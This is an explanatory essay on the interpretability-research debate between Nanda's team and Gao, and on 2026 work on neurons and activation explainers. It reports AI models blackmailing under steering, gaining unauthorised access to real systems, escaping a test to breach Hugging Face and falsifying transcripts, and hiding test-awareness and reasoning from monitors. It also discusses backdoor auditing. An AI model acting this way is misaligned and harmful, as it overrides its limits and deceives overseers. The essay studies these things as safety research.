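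Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and he says that many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point. Researchers are more likely to foresee when a safety method will fail if they know why it works.

Nanda's team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. If they are very different, nearly all experimental safety work loses value, and much of mechanistic interpretability won't carry over. The team grants that foundational science makes more sense for people who expect such a change, and suggests they choose topics that have stayed relevant across many kinds of network, such as superposition.

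Gao agrees with the team that research needs feedback, but he proposes different measures. To test a feature, researchers write an explanation of when it is active, use the explanation to predict its activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. To test a circuit, they can use *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations for others that should make no difference if the proposed account of the circuit is correct. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time.

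As evidence of progress, he compares current results with a circuit that researchers published in 2022. GPT-2 Small uses this circuit to work out which of two names should complete a sentence. It contains more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, and each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The researchers did not try to explain the model's other main type of layer. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over all kinds of training text, not just examples of the task.

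The two results are not directly comparable, because Gao's team trained new models with few connections between their parts, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing model. Gao acknowledges this, and guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. He also accepts that the technique itself cannot scale to the most capable models. He hopes for an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which researchers could learn from to make an interpretable GPT-2.

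Google DeepMind's team sees some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models. The team also wants to judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks. Gao's tests are more informative than an SAE's reconstruction error because they check whether an explanation is correct. But a correct explanation of a small model may not help anyone detect scheming in a large one.

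One commenter thought full understanding was unattainable because no one could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. A less demanding goal would be to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But being certain of an answer would again require understanding the whole model, for much the same reason Nanda had given about hidden deception. Researchers could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. Even this is hard, partly because networks often compensate when a researcher disables one component, and the commenter wasn't sure why anyone would still call this goal ambitious. But the commenter liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it was more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

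A second commenter defended Gao with an argument that doesn't depend on complete understanding. The commenter shared Nanda's early worry that training against an interpretability tool makes it unreliable, which would limit how much developers can gain from pragmatic methods. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of a fault, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter thought this could be achievable in time, partly because AI may be able to do much of the work. This argument is a good reason to keep some people working on the problem, though nobody has yet shown that deeper but incomplete understanding would resist evasion.

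### Whether too many people do basic science

Nanda and his team accept that the most important insights may come from undirected research. They disagree among themselves about how much priority it should have, but agree that some fraction of the field should do it. However, they expect more people to do basic science than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They therefore argue that the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, would probably do more good on a pragmatic project.

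This is a reasonable answer to Ngo, since a field can need unplanned breakthroughs and already have enough people looking for them. But the answer depends on what researchers are doing now, and the team offers no count or survey. The team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. It has the impression that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven basic science, but that is a much broader category.

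The other evidence is thin. Potts, who likes the field's creative chaos, wrote that the thrill of discovery often crowds out practical applications, which fits the team's impression. The ARENA projects of 2023 show that interpretability was popular with newcomers, but not that they preferred basic science within it. Gao sees a shortage of rigorous work. Stricter tests make it harder to produce results that look more impressive than earlier ones, so few researchers want to use them in papers. The team doesn't count SAE research as reverse-engineering, because SAEs leave too much unexplained. So too many people may be exploring whatever interests them while too few attempt the rigorous work Gao wants. An accurate count would help, but people would still have to agree on how much basic science is worth.

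The team also responded to the worry that a two-week limit would end difficult projects. In his talk, Nanda said that most research directions are not fruitful, so researchers need a way to fail fast. In writing, the team said that researchers can treat the limit as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they decide to consciously. This is more lenient than the team's main rule, which allows only one extension without a proxy task. It is also easier to defend, but it relies on researchers to judge their own progress, which the team otherwise warns against.

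### Jack Lindsey's way of working

The study that the team used as its opening example is the hardest to reconcile with its advice. Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic, which carried out the study on Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't usually work towards a task chosen in advance. It takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything, from probes and steering to writing the first words of the model's answer, until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful before then.

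The Sonnet 4.5 project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more. Aiming for that result from the start would have spoiled the experiment, because the researchers could have ended up choosing vectors that simply made the model behave badly. They could safely aim to suppress its awareness of being tested, but not every vector that did so led to blackmail, so this aim gave them too little guidance and they had to explore further.

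Christina Lu led another of these projects, with Lindsey as her MATS mentor. It started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays when it talks to users. Lu's team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the direction in which the activations varied most seemed to represent the Assistant. This suggested an objective test of whether holding the activations at a high value in that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak and less sycophantic without making it less capable. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu's team had tried to start with proxy tasks. Two weeks plus one two-week extension might also have been too little time.

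Nanda's team gives two reasons why most researchers should not copy the approach of Lindsey's team. The first is that Lindsey's team is often among the first to examine a new model's internals and has private data such as training transcripts, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks and has less need to abandon bad ideas quickly. The second is that it has great research taste, a sense of which leads are worth following.

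Privileged access explains the Sonnet 4.5 study well, since people outside Anthropic couldn't have steered the model before its release. It explains the Assistant project less well, because that project's question applies to any chatbot. Taste may explain the project's success, but it is hard for people to judge their own taste in advance. Both examples are also successes, and there is no figure for how many similar explorations failed. The team suggests that people who explore several times without validating anything interesting should consider more focused projects, where they can build skills that make later exploration more productive.

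## Anthropic's new priorities and new findings on neurons, 2026

On 3 December 2026, a year after Nanda's team published its advice, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction. For years its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has spent the past year moving towards research that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also continuing some basic science on how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations.

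The two teams reached this position for different reasons. Nanda's team tested its favourite tool, found that a simple probe did better, and stopped expecting full understanding. Lindsey argues that safety work now needs interpretability, partly because models have started causing real incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

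Investigations like these often need to establish what a model was thinking when it acted, a use of interpretability that Nanda's team had anticipated. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will shape a model. Alignment training often generalises poorly, and Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A second leading team has moved the same way, which gives Nanda's advice some support. But both teams work at companies that release models and have to deal with their faults, so they face similar pressures whether or not the advice is right for other people. Now that Anthropic's team has shifted its effort, it is also less likely that too many people do basic science, as Nanda's team argued.

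### Reasoning that models do not write down

Another of Lindsey's reasons complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Lindsey worries that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

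Nanda's team relied on the model's written reasoning when it investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown command. The same investigation would be harder with a model that didn't write out its reasoning.

Reading the chain of thought is still useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's current monitor of written reasoning wasn't running, but the company said it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked, all on a small scale.

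The decline in readable reasoning affects only some of the simple methods. Steering and probing, which are also on Google DeepMind's list, don't need the model to write anything down. Less readable reasoning may still force researchers to move on to complicated methods sooner, because steering and probing work only if someone has decided what to look for, and a model may have a fault that nobody has thought of.

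One tool for this more open-ended search is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train them together to make the rebuilt activation match the original, without directly rewarding descriptions for being readable or true.

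Good reconstruction had been a poor guide to whether SAEs were useful, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on practical work. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their case studies with independent methods. On an automated benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to training data, which the auditors in the earlier hidden-goal contest had been able to search.

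The tool's developers acknowledge a serious weakness. The first copy is itself a language model, so it may make inferences and describe something that isn't in the activation. The tool also can't show which part of an activation led to which part of a description. An investigator can use the descriptions as leads but needs other evidence before relying on them.

### Neurons that people can read

Nanda's team still considered SAEs useful for exploration. In December 2025, the same month the team published its two posts, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and similar tools for its open Gemma 3 models. But in late 2026, several researchers argued that people can often study a language model's own neurons without training a second network such as an SAE.

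If the new findings on neurons are right, full understanding may be closer than Nanda assumed. The field was pessimistic partly because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things, which researchers explained by superposition.

Nick Cammarata helped establish that explanation but now thinks it was mostly wrong. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to recover. But in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the model with modern changes to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret,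 compared with 99–100% in the new version.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, so a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, which would have made the small networks the most confusing. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent confusion arises because neurons come to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

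Cammarata's evidence for language models is preliminary, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as two separate poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata warns that his own depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

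Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products and so benefits if people believe models are easy to understand. In November, he and four colleagues published more systematic evidence on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%, which suggests most of its computation depends on a small number of strong activations.

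They next traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results by the role the neuron was playing. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A second AI model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
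- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they could have repaired with the best possible prediction.
- Using the descriptions, they produced text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is a fairly easy comparison for the first test, since most of it has nothing to do with a given neuron. The second test is more demanding and resembles the one Gao proposed for features, but it covers only one neuron at a time and only its strong activations. A full explanation of the model would require replacing every neuron at once, and small errors could then add up. The 2.9% figure is an average over text, so some rare and dangerous behaviour could still depend on the weak activations.

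### What a neuron adds to the answer

Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found a simpler reason why neurons had looked so confusing. Most earlier work had described a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what it contributes to the output. When a neuron fires, it adds *a* × *w* to the running total of activations that later layers read. The number *a* depends on the text, but *w* is a fixed direction, so a neuron works like a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

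In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The name didn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate directions like *w* into words. A Jacobian measures how much a small change in one set of numbers alters another. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to produce a single linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add noise that corrupts the average, and they describe a version of the lens that filters out much of it. The readings are therefore approximate, and Shone and Dunlap checked their conclusions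 by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In 2023, Nanda and others had raised the problem that models seem to store each fact across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them.

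This only partly answers Nanda's case against full reverse-engineering, which he made partly because many influences combine to produce even a simple answer. Shone and Dunlap make each influence easier to read but do not reduce the number that must be explained.

People may also learn little from readable neurons about the situations that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the researchers used, because a theory should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The reply proposes trying the method on jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation of a neuron is more informative than reading the prompt, which is much the same comparison that Nanda's team would make.

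Plausible explanations can also be wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods produce convincing explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions and tested their descriptions by prediction, so this problem is less likely to affect their results than it would a collection of striking examples.

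### Neurons against simpler methods

Nanda's team would ask whether any of this helps on a safety task, and whether a simpler method would do as well. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported practical tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day as their first study. They chose neurons by what makes each one fire and what it adds to the output, without training anything or labelling examples.

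These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with DeepMind's test of SAEs, in which a plain probe also won. Neurons would be most useful where nobody has labelled examples, and there they have an advantage over SAEs because the model already contains them.

The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. This is a modest success, because trained steering is not always the best way to control a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, cites the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and further training often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

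Auditing gave more encouraging results. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to look for hidden behaviours. Some of their test models had *backdoors*, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find what the retraining had changed. They also helped explain a failure of *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it, so someone might be able to recover it.

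Interpretability has beaten the baselines on at least one safety task, the auditing benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. But their tool translates activations into prose without explaining the mechanism that produced them, so its success doesn't show that full reverse-engineering is worthwhile. The neuron studies come closer to explaining mechanisms, and their clearest advantage in detection is over keyword and similarity search. Auditors working on real incidents may also lack an unmodified earlier version of the model for comparison.

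### Results and understanding

On 4 December 2026, a prediction market gave Google DeepMind's post a 45% chance of ranking among the top fifty LessWrong posts of 2025. This only forecasts how the forum's readers will rate the post. Some of the arguments others have made about the advice are more useful.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects that the advice makes interpretability compete on unfair terms. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but others judge the researchers who do it against *black-box* methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The essay predicts that the projects that survive will be the ones that improved a measure, even if nobody learned how the model works. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which may help with audits but doesn't reveal a mechanism. The essay recommends that researchers commit either to understanding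 models or to improving the measure.

Nanda's team would presumably accept much of this description. It wants to make AGI go well, so it has no reason to prefer an interpretability method when prompting works better. It also lets researchers validate an explanation by making a prediction that could turn out false, so they can get credit for understanding without beating a black-box method. The objection is stronger when a project is dropped because it lost to a baseline that may soon stop working, such as reading the chain of thought. If future models reveal less in writing, a comparison on today's models could underestimate methods that examine activations. Researchers can allow for this by also testing on models that hide their reasoning.

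Orgad and colleagues would keep practical results as a central test, but not the only one. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They judge the work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action. In their checklist, they tell researchers to start with a specific problem, use realistic models and data, and beat standard baselines such as prompting. This is close to the advice of Nanda's team, but the goal can be anything from a better medical diagnosis to a safer model and doesn't have to concern AGI.

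They also argue that a practical test can serve understanding, because an explanation is less likely to be an artefact of the method that produced it if people can use it to change a model as the explanation predicts. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, also agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data, although its author thinks both sides miss something.

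Orgad and colleagues still consider exploratory work essential, because others can build on it later. Their example is a 2021 study that treated parts of a language model as a key-value memory. It recommended no action, but it led other researchers to methods for editing what a model knows. Cammarata's essay is similarly exploratory, while Shone and Dunlap have begun to test uses for readable neurons. Their finding about unlearning could change which safeguards developers trust.
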